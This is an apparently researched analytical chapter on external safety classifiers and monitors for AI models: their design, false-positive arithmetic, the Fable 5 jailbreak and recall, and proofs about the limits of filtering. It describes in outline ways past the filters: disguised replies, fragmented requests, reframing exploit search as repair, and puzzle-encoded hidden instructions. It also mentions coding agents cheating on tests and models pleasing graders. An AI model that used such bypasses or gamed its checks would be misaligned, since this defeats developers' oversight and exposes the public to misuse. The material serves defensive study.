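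When a classifier checks a reply as the model writes it, users can start reading before the reply is finished. But if the classifier stops the reply partway through, the user keeps the text that has already appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem for sensitive subjects. If the model's internal activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

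The software that acts on the score can fail even when the classifier works. In an early test of Anthropic's system, the classifier flagged the replies to one participant, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag, so the participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic notifies users when it hands a request over from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The hand-over makes a false positive less disruptive, so the developer can set a lower threshold. The hand-over is safe only if the weaker model can't do much harm with the same request.

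### Training from written rules

Anthropic's method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed and what isn't. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests and replies for every category, both harmful and harmless. Software creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks. Finally, the researchers train a language model to label all these examples and a separate set of harmless requests from contractors.

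The harmless examples matter because a classifier that saw toxins only in harmful requests could learn to block any mention of a toxin. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier inspired by Anthropic's, takes this idea further. Its developers divided their rules into 2,940 subcategories and paired each harmful subcategory with harmless requests that covered the same topic in similar words but had a different purpose. They also wrote both kinds of request in 46 languages so that the classifier wouldn't treat an unusual language as a sign of harm.

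Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for replies. After each token *t*, the reply classifier estimated the probability *p*_t that the complete reply would be harmful, and the software blocked the reply if

max(*p*_1, …, *p*_t) > threshold.

A single high estimate was enough, so a long harmless reply had more chances to set off a false alarm than a short one.

### Results of the first version

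The prototype was very hard to jailbreak but refused too much for ordinary use. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

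Anthropic then built a version with smaller classifiers, more harmless examples and new thresholds, and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and could be due to chance.

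The 86% is higher than the success rate of a typical jailbreak, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed on a model with no refusal training. In a random sample of the attacks that human testers had tried against the prototype, about 14% succeeded without classifiers and 0.5% with them. But in both tests, the classifiers stopped roughly 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

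In February 2025 Anthropic opened the newer system to the public for a week, and 339 people tried to break it. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Some of the most successful attacks got the model to disguise its replies so that the output classifier failed to recognise them.

### Judging the reply together with the request

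The disguises exploited a design flaw. The reply classifier never received the request, so an attacker could ask for an answer in code that looked innocent by itself. Attackers could also split a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments and scatter them for the model to reassemble. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Anthropic built in response.

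These attacks also tended to give the attacker worse answers, because the model had to decode the request and disguise its answer. On a difficult science test, one attack cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The new version has an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request. A coded answer is much easier to recognise next to the question that set up the code. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, because a larger model checked every reply.

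The exchange classifier uses a lot of computing power, so the researchers put a less demanding classifier in front of it. This first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% to the exchange classifier. It can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing power but does not annoy a user. Together with other efficiency improvements, this arrangement cut the computing power needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

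#### Reading the model's internal activity

An activation probe made the screening cheaper still. While the main model writes, it computes long lists of numbers at every token. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

*p* = *σ*(**w** · **a** + *b*).

Here **a** is the model's internal activity at one token, **w** and *b* are the values the probe learns, and *σ* converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because the main model has already processed the text. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, around 21,000 times fewer than the roughly 8 billion needed by a small separate classifier.

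Training a probe is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange. A conversation that ends in a harmful answer may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those paragraphs as suspicious. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score was highest, so harmless openings had little effect on training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so one odd word couldn't trigger a block.

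On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the larger separate classifier, though it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining them worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and the separate classifier checks the exchanges the probe flags. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%.

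Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. This is plausible, but recorded attacks can't establish it, because they aren't adapted to the probe.

#### What the redesign achieved

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The cost column covers only the classifiers, with the 2025 design set to 100.

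| Design | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final design costs roughly 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. Part of the drop from 23.7% is probably due to the change in comparison model, since Opus 4 costs more to run than the Sonnet model Anthropic used in 2025.

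The evidence for better protection is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak. They found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found only about four at the rate for the 2025 design, so the difference could partly be luck. Expert testers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks in the design with two classifiers and no probe.

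The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a 2025-style system themselves, it refused 0.073% of queries, and from that baseline the reduction is about a third. The 0.05% includes every query the system flagged during a month of real traffic, including any it correctly blocked.

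### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also uses two checks for biology and cybersecurity, the second requiring more compute than the first, but its first check is a fast classifier that determines only whether an exchange is about one of these subjects. If it is, a language model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules identifies which kind of threat the reply contains, if any, and blocks dangerous replies.

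A topic is usually easier to recognise than an intention. To get past the fast classifier, an attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology, and falsely claiming to be a vaccine researcher wouldn't hide that. The drawback is that the slower model also has to check a lot of ordinary biology, such as homework.

On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. These rates don't account for false alarms, so a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%.

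### Detectors for prompt injection

An injection detector checks a tool's output, such as an email or a web page, before the wrapper passes it to the model. It can't rely on the topic of the text, because an injection may contain a request for something as ordinary as a payment. It has to recognise text meant to direct the agent, even though legitimate emails are also full of requests. PIGuard, the filter in Ma and colleagues' tests, missed disguised attacks and also interfered with ordinary tasks.

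False alarms add up quickly for an agent because one task can involve many documents. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless tool results and an agent reads 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%.

A detector that seems very accurate on single documents could therefore interrupt more than a fifth of such tasks.

Developers can also check what the agent does after reading the text. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data. This could catch a hijacked agent even if the injection looked harmless. But the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so some harm may happen before the monitor pauses the conversation.

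### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless exchanges if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones. The share of blocks that are correct is

95 / (95 + 500) ≈ 16%.

So about five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though the classifier classifies about 99.95% of all exchanges correctly. A single block is poor evidence that a user is malicious. Several blocks are better evidence, but not if the user is a toxicologist whose legitimate work keeps setting off the classifier.

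The average also doesn't show which users are affected. If all 500 mistakes occur in the 1% of exchanges that concern biology, the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of those exchanges. Most users would never notice, but a biologist might be wrongly blocked every day.

#### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. The table shows the effect per million exchanges. The calculation assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges follow two bell curves of equal width, with the distance between them chosen to match the classifier above.

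| Threshold | Harmful exchanges stopped, of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 21 | 79% |
| Fairly high | 90 | 129 | 41% |
| As in the example | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Low | 99 | 4,500 | 2% |

Going from 80 to 90 catches adds about 11 false alarms for each extra catch, while going from 95 to 99 adds about 1,000 for each. Real scores won't follow such tidy curves, and attackers will look for whatever scores low, but the last few catches usually add the most false alarms per catch.

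Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds by setting limits on false positives and then catching as many jailbreaks as those limits allowed. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably limit missed jailbreaks first and accept the false positives that result. Annoying 1,000 users may be acceptable to stop one exchange that could contribute to an epidemic, but not to stop one phishing email.

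Tests of OpenAI's models by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, show a similar trade-off. With safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%. The share of harmless requests that went unanswered rose from 1% with Sol to 4.7% with Astra. OpenAI had changed both the model and its safeguards, so the threshold was not the only cause.

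Benchmark scores can also mislead because of the base rate. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* wrongly flags an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven benchmarks, a good result among open-weight classifiers. At that rate, it would block about 43,000 of every million harmless exchanges. The real number should be far lower, since ordinary traffic is much easier to classify than benchmarks full of borderline cases. Only a test on real traffic can establish it.

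Using two stages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. Even if that 5.5% included every harmful exchange in the example, only about one in 550 exchanges reaching the classifier would be harmful.

### Why developers put the check outside the model

One reason to use a classifier, rather than train the main model to refuse everything the classifier would block, is that a classifier can be updated faster. It is smaller than the main model, and retraining it doesn't risk making the main model worse at something unrelated. When someone finds a new kind of jailbreak, the developer can add examples of it to the training data and retrain the classifier. Outside testers began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reports that it changed its policies and safeguards to deal with all of their findings before the launch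 on 9 July.

Separate classifiers also let developers be stricter about some subjects than others. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to hand over most questions about biology and chemistry, because it wanted to release the model soon and preferred rules that were too broad to ones that were too narrow. It later relaxed one cybersecurity rule so that Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in source code.

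Because classifiers are separate from the model, the same model can serve customers with different permissions. Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted for vetted users. Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. If these safeguards were trained into the model instead, each group would need its own model.

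OpenAI has a similar arrangement for vetted security workers. Defenders use working demonstrations of security flaws to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for such a demonstration with the standard safeguards and 92% with the looser settings. With the looser settings, it still fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test that went beyond the approved defensive work.

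Classifiers are also easier to test, because researchers can run a new one on thousands of recorded exchanges and compare it with the old one without having the main model write new replies. They can also measure how much the classifier adds to the model's own refusals.

How much protection a classifier adds depends on whether it and the model fail on the same requests. Suppose the model complies with 10% of jailbreaks and the classifier misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of jailbreaks get past both. If the classifier misses only jailbreaks that the model complies with, 5% do. OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the model's refusals so that the two fail on the same requests less often.

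Activation probes need little compute, but they lack some of this independence. Internal activity differs from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune new probes for each one, whereas a classifier that reads only text can work with the next model unchanged.

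## Do external classifiers solve the problem or only reduce it?

Classifiers have made serious misuse harder, but they leave a model's dangerous abilities in place for anyone who gets past them. Anthropic accepted that risk when it released Claude Fable 5, which is Claude Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic relied on the stricter safeguards to justify releasing Fable 5 to the public.

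### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. The same day, Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks AI systems, described the team's first results. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that got harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps as an agent. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the team as having made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

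Researchers at Amazon found another way past the safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with senior American officials on 11 June. The next day the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

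The company then trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How serious was the bypass?

The two sides disagree about what Amazon's technique unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the government's view that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the restricted model's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials had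 given no details in their first call, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the technique presented the search for flaws as ordinary program repair, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

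Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, agreed. After reading Amazon's findings, Moussouris said that the prompts drew out "capabilities defenders need" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Anthropic had shown Moussouris the findings, so the review was not independent, but Moussouris had no obvious reason to play them down.

Anthropic's account is better supported than the officials' because it names the models and the results, while the officials gave Fox Business no example of a dangerous ability that the technique had unlocked. If weaker models can find the same flaws, then Amazon's demonstration gave nobody a new ability, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't show that the technique would have failed on harder targets. Amazon's researchers may have used easy targets because they only wanted to show that the safeguard could fail.

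A bypass can do little harm because of what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Many jailbreaks only get these probably harmless requests past the classifiers. More serious ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and it places every jailbreak of the model reported by 30 June in the mildest group.

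AISI's jailbreak seems harder to place there, since Davies described the model's answers and actions as malicious. It received much less public attention than Amazon's. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June, which is consistent with AISI's report because AISI had claimed only progress towards one.

Part of the trouble was that developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily other people can obtain the method. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. It might be rated more serious on effort, since it apparently took little skill.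 The dispute with the government was mostly about how many kinds of harmful task the technique works for, and neither side has published a test of that.

### What the repairs cost

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique. Nasr and colleagues found with published defences that blocking a fixed attack is much easier than blocking an attacker who changes technique in response to the defence.

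In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its restrictions after launch. It had released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, to avoid a delay of weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that the update cut biology-related hand-overs to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions.

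So most of the original blocks were avoidable, because a classifier can learn that a question about a blood test is harmless without knowing who asked it. The remaining blocks are harder to remove, because the text of the request doesn't settle what the person intends. A scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

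Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful questions, but did not report how often it did. Readers therefore can't compare the 85% with any change in the number of harmful requests that get through.

### The case that classifiers are a patch

Critics of classifiers point out that a filter doesn't change the model itself. A user who gets past Fable 5's classifiers is using Mythos 5, apart from any refusals the model has learned. That's true, but refusal training doesn't remove knowledge either, so this is no reason to prefer one method to the other. It does mean that filters have to improve as models become more capable, because each failure can do more damage.

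Another objection is that a filter is usually weaker than the model it guards, so it can misread text that the model interprets correctly. The disguised replies that got past Anthropic's 2025 classifiers are an example. Judging the reply together with the request reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the filter has to use much less compute than the model.

David Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that harmless-looking parts can also add up to a harmful whole. An attacker divides a forbidden task into acceptable questions, asks them in separate conversations or from separate accounts, and combines the answers. A filter that judges each exchange separately can't stop this without also blocking the harmless questions. But the argument doesn't establish how much the attacker gains. Someone who can divide a weapons project into the right questions, and recognise which answers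 are wrong, already has much of the expertise that the filter is supposed to withhold. A capable model might do the dividing, and an open-weight one wouldn't refuse. A developer can look for patterns across conversations, but must store the conversations to do so. Anthropic now stores customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and says this hurts its relations with customers.

Classifiers help much less with cheating. If a coding agent special-cases the tests, its program contains nothing dangerous, and a filter that sees only the program may have no information about what the user wanted. A language model given the full record of the work can often detect the cheating, and the judge in Ghosh's study caught all 55 cheats. But blocking the program still leaves the user without one that does the task, whereas blocking a reply about nerve agents achieves everything the developer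 wanted. An injection detector has the same limitation when it removes a document that the agent needs.

Finally, anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete its filter. Classifiers on closed models therefore protect the public from an ability only while no open-weight model has it. In the Amazon case, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already find the same flaws, but apparently no open-weight model yet had Mythos 5's most advanced abilities. Delaying public access to such abilities is useful if defenders use the time to fix their software.

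### What the proofs about filtering establish

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version of the argument about weak filters: for some language models, no fast filter on prompts can work. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

One such puzzle takes a number *N*, the product of two large primes, and asks for the remainder when *N* divides a huge power of 2:

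2^(2^*t*) mod *N*.

Someone who knows only *N* has to start with 2 and square it *t* times, keeping the remainder after dividing by *N* each time. More computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The person who chose the primes has a shortcut. Take *N* = 7 × 11 = 77 and *t* = 10, so that the exponent is 2^10 = 1,024. This person can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Ten squarings give the same answer but take longer. When the primes have hundreds of digits and *t* is in the billions, the person who chose them still needs almost no time, while everyone else has to do billions of squarings.

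In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent prompt. Where several words would sound equally natural, the attacker's choice among them encodes part of the puzzle. The model recovers the puzzle from those choices, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without solving it, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

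This holds if time-lock puzzles have no shortcut for outsiders, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. Even then, the theorem proves only that such a model can exist, and Fable 5 may not be one. No ordinary model is known to search its prompts for hidden puzzles and obey the solutions. Ball and colleagues accept that the behaviour is contrived, but point out that contrived flaws have turned into real ones. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had looked artificial to take more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform.

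The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. An activation probe does, and it reads the result after the model has already done the slow computation. So the proof doesn't apply to the best current designs, and if anything it supports using them. A probe might still fail to detect the instruction once the model had decoded it.

Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with far more computing time can't detect the harmful prompts. This could matter to a company that runs a model from a developer it doesn't trust, but it has little to do with a developer guarding its own model against strangers.

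In their theorem about replies, Ball and colleagues start with any model and construct another that gives harmful replies which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The construction depends on harm that nobody can detect from the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. By contrast, an expert who reads instructions for making a weapon can see what they are for. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to the classifiers that developers use now, but a stronger one to any plan for filtering the advice of a model that can predict the consequences much better than the filter can.

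Ball and colleagues also argue that if a filter were as capable as the model, the developer could use it in place of the model, and would have to make the filter itself safe. They underrate the advantage of giving the filter a narrow job. An attacker can't make a filter write a forbidden answer if its only output is "allow" or "block", so it offers much less to exploit than a model that writes programs and answers questions. An attacker can still fool it into making the wrong choice.

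### Hours instead of minutes

A defence that can't be perfect may still be worth having if it makes attacks take much more time and resources. Computer Weekly reported that attacks that once took AISI's testers minutes now take hours. In May 2026 the team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The first jailbreak of Fable 5 also took a few hours, but a version that sometimes worked on an agent's longer tasks took two more days.

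These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the subjects and the testers' access all differed. They do suggest that getting a model to carry out a multi-step attack takes more work than getting an answer from it. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes the increase in resistance to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models, and reports that scores on capability tests account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models (*R*² = 0.097).

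Needing six hours of an expert's time is a real obstacle for an angry teenager, but a negligible one for a government weapons programme or a criminal group with millions to gain. Once someone has spent those hours finding a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in almost no time.

What happens after the discovery therefore matters as much as the discovery itself. Suppose an attacker needs *f* hours to find a jailbreak, uses it for *w* hours until the developer closes it, and then starts again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

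*w* / (*w* + *f*).

| Hours to find a jailbreak | Time until the developer closes it | Share of time with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | two weeks | 98% |
| 60 | two weeks | 85% |
| 6 | 6 hours | 50% |
| 60 | 6 hours | 9% |

All the figures except the six hours are invented, though two weeks is roughly how long Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the reported bypass. Making jailbreaks ten times harder to find helps little if each one works for two weeks, but it helps a great deal if the developer notices quickly. The calculation leaves out the chance that the developer closes the attacker's account or never notices the jailbreak.

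Anthropic's strategy for Fable 5 follows this reasoning. The company thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present and expects someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them difficult to develop, and to detect and stop the ones that work. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the repair and considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

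### A filter that never leaked

The best-looking result for filtering comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. In April they tested nine configurations, from no defence to all defences combined, and only the two with an output filter had no leaks. They call the attacks prompt injection, although the attacker was the user.

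The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off its safety filters. A second copy of the model tried to extract them. It made ten attempts per round, kept the five best and rewrote them for the next round. It also tried new strategies from a list of more than 40. Each reply received a leak score of up to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and less for other parts of the system prompt. The researchers treated a score of 0.9 as a critical leak.

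| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of user input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Everything except the output filter | none in 500 |
| Output filter alone | none in 500 |
| Everything together | none in 500 |

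The output filter is a few lines of ordinary software that block a reply if it contains text from the system prompt, so it isn't a classifier in the sense used for Fable 5. Arguments in a prompt or reply can't change what it blocks, because it doesn't interpret text. But it misses a secret that the model paraphrases, encodes or spells out letter by letter. The researchers' scoring misses these leaks too, because it also searches for exact text. The filter would block nearly any reply that counted as a leak, so the test's design almost guaranteed the perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that both methods miss disguised leaks.

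The input screening included the component most like a learned classifier, a language model that checked each message for signs of an attack. This defence failed before any other, though after the unprotected model. The checker was a general model given instructions, not one trained to detect attacks. Each defence that broke also seems to have had only one long run, so the order might change in another test.

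The more useful finding is that the other defences, each of which leaked badly when used alone, let through 23 partial leaks in 5,000 attacks when combined without the output filter. None of these leaks scored above 0.1, and a single secret was worth 0.3, so no reply contained even one secret in readable form. One would expect this if the defences tend to fail on different attacks.

Deep and colleagues mostly work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product. Their general advice is still sound where the forbidden output is a short, known list, such as passwords, because software can check a reply against that list exactly. A system-level defence can check a payment against a list of approved accounts in the same way. Nobody can write such a list for dangerous biology, so developers have to use classifiers that learn from examples and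 can make mistakes.

The test also gives a reason to distrust short trials. The defence that lasted longest before it broke had leaked almost nothing in its first 25 rounds, with a worst score of 0.05. In most cases the attacker made little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded. If testers report finding no universal jailbreak in a given number of hours, the defence may be strong, or they may have stopped too early.

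### Holding back a model until its filters improve

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Amodei, 2026, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. The essay argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

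With the pause, Anthropic, which has probably published more about classifiers than any other company, in effect admitted that its existing ones were not enough. This doesn't mean that the classifiers had become worse, since a filter that was adequate for Fable 5 can be inadequate for a successor that could do more damage in the wrong hands. In June Anthropic had accepted overly broad filters so that it could launch earlier, but by November it chose to delay its newest models.

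## Why has safety not improved as fast as capability?

Anthropic held back its newest models until its misuse filters improved, conceding that one kind of safety had fallen behind capability. Researchers disagree about how general the problem is and whether greater capability alone will fix it.

### A prediction and a more hopeful view

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI raised the possibility that robustness, or how well a system holds up when someone tries to make it fail, would keep lagging behind average performance. FAR.AI put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society at 20%, of solving it later at 45%, and of never solving it at 35%. It counted the problem as solved as long as attackers couldn't in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

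The prediction has held up so far. The best models of 2026 resist nearly every prompt injection written in advance, but in a third of their scenarios, DeepMind's attacking agents still hijacked the strongest Gemini model they tested. FAR.AI acknowledged that more capable systems are often more robust, and it didn't predict that robustness would stop improving.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they sketch Barak's intuitions instead of plotting data. Barak also thinks that models have passed the point where people can reliably supervise everything they do, and that alignment has kept improving anyway, partly because models can monitor other models. This monitoring would stop working if the models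 began to collude.

The two views are compatible, since safety and capability can both improve while the gap between them persists. It is harder to say whether making models more capable also makes them safer. If it does, developers can expect much of the improvement in safety to come as they build better models; otherwise, they need to work on safety separately.

Recent releases don't show steady improvement. Franco's updated *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* adds Claude Fable 5.1 to the models tested. The two kinds of attack that Franco ran against all three models succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, the oldest, 2.72% against Fable 5, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest. Anthropic had relaxed a cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise if the filters were active in the test.

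It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI's models are getting steadily safer. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes this. OpenAI later added a note to Astra's system card saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't show the model is reliable across settings. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, "pretty misaligned" because it is good at pleasing an AI grader and bad at working out what the user wanted. Yet the same model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's December test. Mowshowitz's judgment is one heavy user's impression, but Gray Swan's test had 25 scenarios and could easily miss the problem.

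### Does robustness come with scale?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, an early large study, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are harder to fool. They trained models of many sizes, from 7.6 million parameters up, to make simple judgements, such as whether an email is spam. An attacker then added a few tokens chosen to change the model's answer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, making a model about 50 times larger made it easier to fool.

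Training the models on attacked examples was much more reliable. Five rounds of training cut the attacks' success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found a much closer link between capability and robustness in newer models. It tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. The attacker's success dropped sharply when the target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out when they fitted a curve to the results. Later Llama models did not have this advantage.

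Other comparisons have found only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven models, too few to establish a trend. The smallest Llama model was more vulnerable than the larger ones but less vulnerable than a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For prompt injection, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models and found a correlation of −0.28 between MMLU-Pro scores and attack success. The correlation in the Gray Swan competition was −0.31. Capability therefore accounts for only 8% to 10% of the variation in attack success, based on the squares of these correlations.

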